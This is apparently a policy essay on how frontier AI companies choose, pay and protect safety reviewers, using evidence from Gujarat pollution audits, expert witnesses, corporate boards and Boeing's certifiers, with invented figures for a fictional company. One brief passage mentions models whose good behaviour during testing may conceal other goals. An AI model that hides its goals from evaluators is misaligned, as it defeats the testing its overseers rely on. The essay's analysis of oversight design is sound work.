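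Nemeth recommends a more demanding exercise for people who have no dissenter to consult. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she suggests spending several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong, then answering questions about them. An accepter on a safety team could do this before each major release. It would take a few days and wouldn't require the company to hire anyone it distrusted.

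### When an objector is the better reviewer

An objector's advantage in finding evidence helps only if the objector can get the data and then convince somebody. For a model that really is dangerous, the chance that a reviewer's evidence changes the decision is

P(gets the data) × P(finds the danger) × P(convinces the executives).

The table gives invented figures for an objector who expects to find danger and an accepter whom the executives trust.

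| Situation | Gets the data | Finds the danger | Convinces the executives | Changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepter | 90% | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| Objector with guaranteed access and checkable evidence | 90% | 70% | 60% | 38% |
| Objector whose access the executives can limit | 50% | 70% | 60% | 21% |
| Objector whose evidence is hard to check | 90% | 70% | 30% | 19% |

To be more useful than a reviewer who agrees with the company, one who disagrees needs both guaranteed access and evidence that others can check. Some safety work comes close to providing such evidence. If a tester shows that a model can break into a well-protected system, a colleague can repeat the attack. It is much harder to check a judgment that a model's good behaviour during testing conceals other goals, and executives may dismiss it if it comes from someone who opposed the model from the start. Agreeing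 on the test and the threshold in advance would make it harder for executives to dismiss the result and for the reviewer to exaggerate it.

The executives must also be willing to change their minds. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that test results can sometimes change the minds of a company's leaders, or at least that leaders sometimes accept them. If executives intend to release a model whatever the tests show, the last probability is close to zero for both reviewers, and better evidence won't help unless it reaches a board or regulator that can act on it. A reviewer with the power to stop the release could help, but that job requires different qualities. An objector who would refuse every model doesn't need to test any of them, while an accepter with a real fear of AI would have to decide which ones to stop. The case for hiring objectors is therefore stronger for testing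 jobs than for a post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

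## What other fields show about who picks the checker

Frontier companies seem to have no safety staff appointed by outsiders, so the evidence on such appointments has to come from other fields. Researchers have studied who chooses and pays pollution auditors, expert witnesses and company directors, and several inquiries have examined the engineers who certify Boeing's aircraft. The best evidence comes from pollution auditing, because a lottery decided which factories could choose their own auditors.

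### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. A factory could reportedly buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who charged so little probably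 had not taken all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants to operate under new rules for two years.

The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to use. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who falsified readings on ten separate visits would have had only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never being checked on any of them. In the second year, pay depended on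 accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### What changed in the reports

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants that still chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. A reading in that range kept the client out of trouble and saved the auditor the cost of measuring.

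Across all pollutants, 29% of readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Cheating continued under the new rules, with auditors still reporting 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit when the true figure was 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two sets separates the effect of the rules from differences between auditors. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired them directly. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the new rules worked by changing how the same firms reported rather than by bringing in more honest firms.

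In that comparison, an audit firm with several teams might have sent its more careful people to the plants where someone would check their work. The comparison is also a weaker test of honesty than comparing each firm's readings with the colleges' repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues did that too, but with far less data. The firms again seemed more accurate under the new rules, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

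In Gujarat, much of the improvement apparently came from auditors who had been doing the job badly and started doing it better. This is the experiment's most important result for AI companies, because people who want outsiders to appoint safety staff usually expect the outsiders to find better candidates.

### What changed in the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced this estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

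The dirtiest plants did nearly all of the cleaning up, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the board rarely threatened plants that were only slightly over it. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened in over 70% of cases to close the plant or cut off its power. It did so in less than 10% of cases when the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest report and mostly carried on as before.

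An honest report on an AI model would probably have just as little effect if nobody penalised the company for ignoring it. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, so its testers' findings could have consequences if they reach the committee.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate assignment

Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plant's choice of auditor. Testing every combination of the changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small are unlikely to give a reliable answer.

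The researchers also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the price at 10,000 rupees, the auditors could not have afforded to take the samples. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the money without taking the samples.

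There is some evidence about individual parts of the new rules. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under those rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. The bonus is the most likely reason, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants that had hired them directly if the colleges had recently checked their work at one of those plants, even though the plants still chose their own auditors. Payment and checking may therefore explain much of the improvement that a casual reader would attribute to random assignment.

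The closest equivalents at AI companies are outside assessors, such as the four organizations now examining OpenAI's models. A company or regulator could copy the repeat checks by having a second team rerun a random fifth of the tests without notice. This would work only for results that a second team can reproduce, such as a server break-in.

The Gujarat auditors also presumably knew they were making up numbers, whereas an accepter who approves a model usually believes it is safe enough. Better pay and surprise checks can make lying unprofitable, but they are less likely to change an honest opinion that suits the employer.

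### Expert witnesses and the side that hires them

Research on expert witnesses has shown that honest opinions can shift too. In American courts, psychologists and psychiatrists often testify about how dangerous an offender is, and experts for the prosecution tend to see more danger than experts for the defence. Lawyers may look for experts who already lean their way, or experts may come to favour whoever hired them, which is called the allegiance effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that real cases mix the two.

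In an invented example, three experts would give an offender scores of 20, 25 and 30 if nobody had hired them. The defence picks the expert who would say 20, and the prosecution picks the one who would say 30. Each expert then shifts their score two points in their client's favour, so the court hears 18 and 32. Of the 14-point gap, 10 points come from the lawyers' choices and 4 from allegiance. If a judge assigned experts to the two sides by lottery, the average gap would fall to the 4 points that come from allegiance.

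In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers had hired all of them, but randomly assigned some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard measures of risk.

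Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The difference varied, reaching 0.85 standard deviations at its largest. At that size, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no allegiance. Lawyers choosing sympathetic experts can't explain the difference, because lawyers didn't choose the experts. The researchers concluded that allegiance affected some of the experts but not all.

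The experts apparently did not notice their own bias. The researchers later sent them their scores to compare with the others', but the experts remained confident in their objectivity, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist at the University of South Florida, told the magazine that colleagues readily accept that bias is a problem but don't think it affects them.

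A safety employee has a much longer relationship with an AI company than these experts had with their supposed clients, as well as colleagues they like and shares that rise when a model sells. These ties could strengthen the allegiance effect, although the study did not test this. On the other hand, courts are openly adversarial, and an expert for the defence knows which answer the lawyer wants. An AI company that sincerely wants to hear about dangers gives its testers a less one-sided signal.

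The experiment suggests that changing only how objectors are hired may not be enough. If an outside panel chooses an objector who then joins the company's staff and reports to its head of research, the panel has addressed the problem that arises when lawyers choose their own experts. But the objector may still come to favour the employer's views without realising it, and nobody could identify when it happened.

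### When chief executives help choose directors

A company's directors are supposed to supervise its chief executive, who often has some say in choosing them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied 766 appointments of outside directors at large American companies in the mid-1990s. They counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee.

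Companies whose chief executive helped choose directors appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, who had conflicts of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, share prices reacted less favourably than they did at other companies. Investors apparently doubted that these directors were as independent as described.

The companies did not choose at random which chief executives would take part, so something else may explain the pattern. A chief executive who has run a company well for ten years may have earned both a seat on the committee and a friendly board. Investors may also react less to a new director at a company that needs less supervision. Share prices also measure only what investors expected of the directors, not how the directors behaved.

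In *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) studied whether audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, reduced restatements, which are corrections of accounts that turned out to be wrong. Companies with independent, financially expert audit committees had fewer restatements when the chief executive had no formal part in choosing directors. When the chief executive did take part, the same qualifications brought no clear benefit.

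This fits the worry that a company can meet every written test of independence and still have a compliant reviewer. But a chief executive who insists on choosing directors may also put more pressure on the accountants, and that alone could lead to more errors. Restatements are also an imperfect measure, because companies can correct only the mistakes that someone discovers.

American rules have since kept chief executives out of the formal nomination process. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, 2023) found that powerful chief executives still seem to influence who oversees the accounts, partly through social ties with the directors who make the nominations. At their companies, the more effective financial experts were less likely to chair the audit committee. Where such experts were missing, these chief executives used more accounting discretion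 to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts.

Bedford found no evidence that the experts were avoiding these companies, which suggests the companies were screening them out. The opposite is probably true at frontier AI companies, where most objectors never apply. The result is a correlation, and companies with powerful chief executives may be unusual in other ways. But it shows that a formal ban may achieve little if members of the nominating panel are friends of the person they are supposed to exclude.

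A rule change can give better evidence than a comparison of companies that chose their own arrangements. In December 1999, the main American stock exchanges began to require audit committees of at least three directors, all independent. In *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes*, Kim and Klein (2017) studied how share prices responded to the rule and what happened afterwards to the companies it affected. They found no evidence that the rule raised companies' market value or improved their financial reporting.

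The rule changed who was eligible but left the choice with the same people, so companies could comply by finding independent directors the chief executive liked. Companies with poor committees may also have had good reasons for them, or the benefits may have been too small to detect. Either way, a law requiring AI companies to hire "independent" heads of safety might lead them to hire people who meet the definition but change very little.

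### Executives who outlast the person who hired them

Some senior staff were appointed by a previous chief executive, so researchers can study people who work under a boss who did not hire them. In the research on yes-men mentioned earlier, Landier and colleagues used this to measure the independence of top executives at large American companies.

The 2005 version of their paper covers 1992 to 2002 and has 11,179 observations, each of one company in one year. For each, the researchers calculated the share of top executives who had arrived after the current chief executive took over. A higher share meant the executives were less independent. After adjusting for obvious influences, such as how long the chief executive had been there and whether the company had hired that person from outside, they found that yearly return on assets was about 1.5 percentage points lower when executives were less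 independent by one standard deviation.

Acquisitions give a more direct test of whether anyone restrained the boss. For purchases worth more than $300 million, the researchers compared the buyer's share price with what a standard model would predict. After four years, companies with more independent executives had lost about 15% relative to that prediction, and the others almost 30%. A different method showed no average loss in either group, but the companies with more independent executives still did better over periods of two years or more. The version published in 2013 used data up to 2009, and strategy+business' *The Power of “Independent” Senior Executives* gives its figures as 16% and about 45%.

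The researchers think independent executives discourage bad ideas without having to revolt, even though the chief executive is their boss. A chief executive who needs a sceptical finance chief to carry out a takeover will think harder before proposing it. If this interpretation is right, a head of safety whom the current chief executive did not choose might prevent some reckless plans in the same way.

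Cause and effect could also run the other way. A company in trouble often brings in a new chief executive, who replaces the top team, and good executives may leave when they see trouble coming. Landier and colleagues found that changes among the executives tended to come before changes in profits, even two years before, but they concede that they have no "smoking gun". A new chief executive can also dismiss inherited executives, so those who remain are the ones the old boss hired and the new boss decided to keep.

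By this measure, the leading AI companies have very few independent safety staff. Dario Amodei has been chief executive of Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so nobody there joined before he took over, although his co-founders arrived with him. Sam Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019, and nearly all of its present staff joined later. A comparison would become possible if either left, because the successor would inherit a safety team that someone else had hired.

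### How Boeing came to choose its own certifiers

Pollution auditors and company directors are officially outsiders. The engineers who certify American aircraft are a closer match for AI safety staff, because many of them work for the manufacturer whose designs they approve.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own engineers to check compliance on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these engineers individually and they dealt directly with its staff, though the manufacturer paid them. A 2005 rule let the FAA delegate to a whole company instead. After Boeing moved to this system in 2009, it selected the engineers itself and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office with fewer than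 50 staff oversaw them.

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020.

According to the committee, one of Boeing's authorised engineers asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and this flaw later contributed to both crashes. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four authorised engineers knew about this, but none of them told the FAA.

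The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised engineers who replied, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. An international panel of aviation regulators had also found signs of undue pressure on these engineers in its October 2019 review.

These findings show that engineers under the company's authority sometimes noticed a danger and did not report it to the regulator. Nobody surveyed a comparable group under the older system, so we don't know whether engineers appointed by the FAA would have done better. A committee of experts appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. American airlines had become much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation.

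Government employees did not always resist pressure from the manufacturer either. According to the House committee, FAA specialists objected that the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from engine debris, but their managers overruled them and sided with Boeing, which had said a change would be impractical so late in the programme. Boeing had also told the FAA too little about how powerful MCAS had become, so some of the people who might have objected did not know what they were approving.

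### The 2020 reform

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new engineer whom an aircraft manufacturer selects for this work. The manufacturer still nominates, screens, employs and pays them. In the terms used for Halden, the invented AI company, the law moved only approval to an outsider.

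The law also deals with pressure on the engineers after their appointment. It forbids supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with the engineers' certification work, whether by threatening and harassing them or by assigning them conflicting duties, and the FAA can fine supervisors who do. It also protects the engineers' right to contact the FAA directly and gives them an adviser there, so they can raise doubts with someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the delivery date.

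The same law set up an expert panel to review how companies with delegated authority managed safety. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had made interference and retaliation harder by reorganizing the management of its authorized engineers, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

There seems to be no published figure for how often the FAA has rejected a manufacturer's candidate, or for whether the engineers have objected more since 2022. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the approval requirement has changed who gets the work or only added paperwork. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the requirement or to the ban on interference, because the same law introduced both. The Gujarat study had the same problem, but it had a comparison group, which is missing here.

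### Selection, payment and removal

The table shows which powers differed in each case.

| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who could remove | Main obstacle to isolating the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors | Differed | Differed | Differed | Repeat checks and bonuses came in the same package |
| Forensic experts | Same for all | Same for all, though the experts believed otherwise | Not tested | None, but the study tested only allegiance |
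| Company directors | Differed | Same | Not tested | Strong chief executives may run different companies |
| Top executives | Differed | Same | Same, the current chief executive | Failing companies replace their executives |
| Aircraft certifiers, since 2022 | Company still selects, FAA approves | Same | Company, with new limits on pressure | No comparison group |

Almost all the evidence about selection alone comes from boards and executives, and it is suggestive but open to other explanations. The two experiments are much better designed, and both show people with similar views behaving differently because their circumstances differed. The same Gujarat audit firms became more truthful when the way they were assigned, paid and checked changed. Forensic experts read a file differently merely because they believed one side had hired them.

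None of these studies tests the power to remove a checker separately from the power to choose one. Gujarat's factories lost both powers over their auditors at the same time. The research on executives suggests that people can restrain a boss who can fire them, but it can't show how much more they would do with secure jobs. The Boeing findings suggest that some engineers would have said more, since nearly three in ten survey respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure.

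Choosing a different kind of reviewer mostly changes whether they judge a decision unsafe, while secure pay and tenure mostly change whether they act on that judgment. In the invented figures used earlier, multiplying the two chances gave a 20% chance of dissent for the accepter (0.5 × 0.4) and 16% for the objector (0.8 × 0.2).

Suppose an outside body chooses the objector, but the company pays the salary and can end the job. If allegiance gradually lowers the objector's recognition of unsafe decisions from 80% to 65%, while willingness to act stays at 20%, the chance of dissent falls to 0.65 × 0.2 = 13%. Now suppose the company hires the accepter, but an outside fund pays the salary and managers can't dismiss the accepter. If that raises the accepter's willingness to act from 40% to 60%, while recognition stays at 50%, the chance of dissent rises to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. For an objector with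 the same protection, whose recognition stayed at 80% and whose willingness to act rose to 40%, it would be 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%.

Different numbers would change the order, and no study has measured these rates for AI safety staff. But the better experiments changed people's circumstances rather than their personalities, so protecting a reviewer's pay and job seems more likely to have an effect than letting an outsider nominate the reviewer while the AI company still controls the salary.

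## Independent hiring panels and external nomination

Outsiders could help appoint safety staff in several ways, each taking different powers away from the company's managers. Other employers have used such arrangements for years. The table shows who holds the main powers over six existing posts.

| Post | Who nominates | Who can reject | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief internal auditor | Usually management | Board of directors | Board of directors |
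| Judge in England and Wales | Independent commission | A minister or senior judge, with reasons | For senior judges, the Crown, if both Houses of Parliament ask |
| Union safety representative in Britain | Union | Nobody | Union |
| Senior manager at a British financial firm | The firm | Regulator | The firm or the regulator |
| Municipal auditor in Italy | Mostly a lottery from an official register | Nobody | Town council, for failing to do the job |
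| Data protection officer in the EU | The company | Nobody | The company, but not for doing the job |

### Appointment by independent directors

A chief internal auditor checks whether a company's managers are properly controlling its risks, and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should create this post. Directors work part-time and hear about risks mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. At Halden, the invented AI company, a chief risk officer would tell the directors how dangerous a model was, and the chief auditor would tell them how far to trust that estimate. The auditor might report that the people who built the model had also graded its tests.

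Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies that sign it a reason to create one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must make somebody responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its most serious risks adequately. The Code lets each company decide who that is.

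Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief auditor, with advice from managers. The board should also meet the auditor at least once a year without managers present. Managers handle the auditor's pay and performance review after asking for the board's views, so an auditor who displeases them may lose a bonus even if the board keeps the auditor in the job.

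The directors may not have much choice about whom to appoint either. The standards suggest that they review résumés and join interviews, but don't require them to run the search. Halden's directors chose Lind from two candidates whom managers had already approved. They could have avoided this screening by hiring their own recruiter and reading all the applications.

A company can also agree with its auditor and board to drop one of the standards' conditions, as long as the auditor records the reasons and what will replace it. An auditor who disagrees can record that the company doesn't meet the standards and show this to an outside assessor. The standards therefore make weakening an auditor's independence awkward but don't prevent it.

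OpenAI could adopt this design without creating a new body. The nonprofit board committee that Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 can already halt releases, and it could also appoint and remove the head of safety. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the safety teams, so its members should know some of the candidates. The design would work less well at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board.

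Reporting lines would also have to change. The internal auditors' standards treat it as a warning sign when an auditor reports to an executive whose work the auditor reviews, unless that person is the chief executive. OpenAI's head of safety, though not an internal auditor, reports to someone who also oversees research. If directors appointed the head of safety but kept that reporting line, the same executive would still decide what the safety teams worked on.

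### A panel with an outside majority

In England and Wales, an independent commission with a lay chair has selected judges since 2006. It advertises vacancies, assesses the applicants and recommends one for each post. The minister or senior judge responsible can reject that person or ask the commission to reconsider, but has to give reasons and can't appoint somebody the commission hasn't selected.

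Halden could set up a similar panel, with two of its own researchers and five outsiders, to choose its head of testing. Halden could reject the panel's choice once, in writing. But if the chief executive could dismiss the new head a month later, that person would have much less job security than a judge.

Somebody also has to choose the panel. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares how companies have appointed outside advisers. Axon, which makes Tasers, let its directors appoint the first members of its AI ethics board. Meta used a special committee to appoint the first members of its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board now selects new members itself, and the public can suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice.

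Schuett and colleagues generally prefer Meta's method. They think a panel should pick its own successors, because a company that keeps appointing new members can gradually change the panel's views. They would let a member be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision the member had made. These rules would suit a hiring panel too.

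An outside panel can bind a company by contract, but the company can still break the contract and hire someone else. The worst legal consequence is having to pay damages. For a company worth over a trillion dollars, bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent.

The outsiders would also need help judging technical skill. If only the two Halden researchers on the panel understand how to test a model for deception, they could call a difficult candidate weak, and the other five may believe them. Including someone who tests models for a government could reduce this problem.

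### Google's external council

Google announced an external council on AI in March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google wanted them to discuss difficult issues such as facial recognition at four meetings that year, and planned to publish a summary.

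Google abolished the council nine days after announcing it, before it had ever met. Within a week of the announcement, one person had declined the invitation, according to Time, and Google employees had started a petition against Kay Coles James, the Heritage Foundation's president, over views they described as anti-transgender, anti-gay and anti-immigrant. More than 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters signed it, according to Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019). A source had told Axios that Google meant to keep James because it wanted a range of opinions.

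Google's council could only give advice, so we can infer little from its collapse about how a panel with real power would behave. The collapse does show the risk of letting a company choose its own outsiders. Google picked all eight members, apparently without asking the staff, and no outside body had a reason to defend them. Google could also abolish the whole council to end a dispute about one member. A hiring panel would be safer if several organizations each appointed a member and the company needed their consent to close it.

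Axon's board lasted three years. The company appointed outsiders to it and paid them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In 2022 Axon announced, without first consulting the board, that it would develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools, and nine of the 11 members publicly resigned. They gave up far less money by resigning than an employee with shares in an AI company would. Axon later created a new council, which advises on a limited number of products.

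### Nomination by staff, professional societies and regulators

British law lets employees choose some of the people who check on their employer. Under regulations from 1977, a recognised trade union can appoint safety representatives from the workforce, and the employer can't veto the choice. The representatives can inspect the workplace, investigate complaints and see relevant documents, and they get paid time off to do it. It is illegal for an employer to dismiss them for this work. British representatives can't order work to stop, although safety representatives in Sweden can halt dangerous work until a government inspector makes a decision.

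Few frontier AI researchers seem to belong to a recognised union, so the staff of an AI company would probably have to elect their representatives. The voters would be people the company had already hired, so an objector would need many accepters' votes to win. Staff also don't always want a stricter check on their leaders, as OpenAI's employees showed when they backed Sam Altman against the board. Even an elected accepter would have an advantage over an appointed one, because managers couldn't take the post away. To give objectors a chance, the company could promise an interview to any candidate nominated by 5% of the staff.

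A professional society of AI testers could nominate people who would never apply to the company. It could also expel members who approved tests they hadn't run, so testers would risk their membership by giving in to a manager. No such society seems to exist for frontier AI. Its founders would probably come from the nonprofits and training programmes that already supply the companies with staff, and many of its members would work for the companies it was meant to check.

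Regulators, who would hear about accidents at several companies, could also nominate candidates. But a regulator that had nominated Halden's head of testing would share the blame if that person missed something, and might be slow to admit the mistake. A government that wants its country to lead in AI might also prefer nominees who are reluctant to delay a model.

All three kinds of nomination fail if the company can keep rejecting names until it gets one it likes. Halden could agree to choose from a list of three, or to give the nominating body written reasons for rejecting all of them. It would also have to give up the right to remove the appointee at will, except in the union model, where the union already holds that power.

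### Regulatory approval of the company's choice

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, companies choose their own candidates for senior posts, but a regulator can refuse them. The regime began in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in the regulators, and covers senior posts at financial firms, including heads of risk and internal audit. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that a firm first checks that its candidate is "fit and proper". The regulator must then approve the candidate before the firm can make the appointment. The United States has used a similar process to approve aircraft manufacturers' certifiers since 2022.

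Such a check mainly tests whether the candidate is honest and competent. An accepter with a good record would pass easily, and the regulator would have no say over the objectors the company had turned down. Approval could therefore keep out the worst candidates but would have little effect on which of the others were hired. An AI regulator could go further by asking for evidence that the candidate had once opposed an employer's decision, and checking it with colleagues who had supported the decision.

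A regulator that had to approve safety appointments would also know whenever a post changed hands. It would know, for example, whether OpenAI has a head of preparedness, which outsiders still don't know, and it could ask the previous holder why they left.

The British regime also shows how such a rule can weaken once the crisis is over. In April 2026 the government said it would change the law so that, for some posts, firms would only have to do their own check and then notify the regulator. It wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. Most of the 58 responses to its consultation favoured more flexibility, but a minority feared that pressure from a firm's headquarters could lead to unsuitable appointments. In October, the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) set out proposals that would greatly reduce the number of posts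 facing enhanced checks. Lawyers warned that this could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

The firms had some grounds for complaint. Regulators have had up to three months to decide on each candidate, although they now aim for two. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models came out roughly every 110 days, so a three-month vacancy could last nearly a whole release cycle. Britain deals with part of this problem by allowing some delay in the paperwork. Since April, firms have had up to 12 weeks to submit an application, according to the FCA, the financial conduct regulator. An AI company would need a deputy with the legal authority to delay a release in the meantime.

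Extending approval to every tester would make less sense. British firms must also certify each year that many employees below the senior ranks are fit, and large firms told the Treasury that this meant thousands of assessments. Several said the certificate had become a formality.

### Assignment from an outside pool

An outside body could also employ the reviewers and send them to the companies. Italy has chosen most of its municipal auditors by lot from a register since 2012, and the pollution experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories at random. For AI, an independent fund could collect a fee from every frontier company, hire testers and assign them by lottery for a year at a time. A company could refuse a tester who had a conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival, but couldn't request a particular tester or dismiss one for being critical.

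This design would do the most to change who applies. An objector who would never apply to Anthropic might well join a public body that sent people there, just as someone who dislikes banks might become a bank inspector. The fund would also set the pay, so the reviewer wouldn't need to please the company's managers to earn a bonus.

It would need a lot of people, however. If five companies each took six reviewers, and each reviewer spent two years elsewhere after a year at a company, the pool would need 90 people, or 9% of the 1,000 qualified researchers in the invented example. The fund would also need a separate lottery for each subject, since a specialist in viruses would be little help with a test for hacking.

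Reviewers who stay for only a year may also leave just as they start to understand the company. Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which a permanent chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. The directors could appoint the chief auditor, and the specialists could come from the pool. A reviewer who hoped to join the company later would still have a reason to be gentle, so the fund would probably have to bar reviewers from joining it for a few years, which would make them harder to recruit.

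### Protecting a reviewer the company chose

EU law protects data protection officers from pressure by their employers but gives outsiders no part in choosing them. Many organizations that handle personal data must appoint an officer to check that they follow data protection law. The employer picks the officer but may not tell them how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management.

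A company can still dismiss an officer for another reason, or claim that it is doing so. In 2018 the German firm Leistritz dismissed its officer and said it was outsourcing the work as part of a restructuring. German law is stricter than the EU's and requires a serious reason even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Germany could keep this rule, provided it didn't undermine data protection, for instance by shielding an officer who could no longer do the job properly.

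AI companies reorganize so often that they would need something like the German rule. Suppose Halden's chief executive needed the independent directors' consent to dismiss Lind or give Lind's tests to another team. Halden could still have chosen a timid person in the first place, and Lind would still have to notice the danger. But if Lind refused to clear a model in March, the chief executive couldn't reassign the biology tests in April without the directors' consent.

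### What each reform would change

The hypothetical example of 1,000 researchers, in which objectors ended up as 5% of the staff, can show roughly how much these reforms might achieve.

If an independent panel made the interviews completely fair, objectors would pass as often as accepters instead of half as often. The odds that a staff member is an objector would double from 0.052 to 0.104, and objectors' share of the staff would rise to 9%. If the company instead kept its old interviews, but outside nomination brought in enough objectors that they applied as often as accepters rather than a quarter as often, the odds would quadruple from 0.052 to 0.208, and objectors would make up 17% of the staff.

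A panel that can choose only from the people who apply therefore does less than a wider pool would. To bring objectors' share to 17%, it would have to pass them twice as often as accepters, and the company could fairly complain of bias. The panel's reputation might help, though. If objectors trusted it enough to apply at a rate of 20% instead of 10%, their share would reach 17% with fair interviews.

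More objectors don't necessarily mean more dissent. Suppose 60% of objectors and 20% of accepters are willing dissenters. At the start, willing dissenters make up

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22%

of the staff. Fair interviews raise this to 24%, and the wider pool to 27%. Suppose instead that the company hires exactly as before, but protection from removal makes accepters braver, so that 30% of them would dissent. The total is then 31%, even though the share of objectors hasn't changed.

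This result depends heavily on how many accepters would dissent without protection. If only 2% would, and protection raises that by half, to 3%, the wider pool does much better.

| Reform | Objectors' share of staff | Willing dissenters, if 20% of accepters would dissent at the start | Willing dissenters, if 2% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| Equal interview pass rates | 9% | 24% | 7% |
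| Equal application rates | 17% | 27% | 12% |
| Protection from removal | 5% | 31% | 6% |
| Equal application rates and protection | 17% | 35% | 13% |

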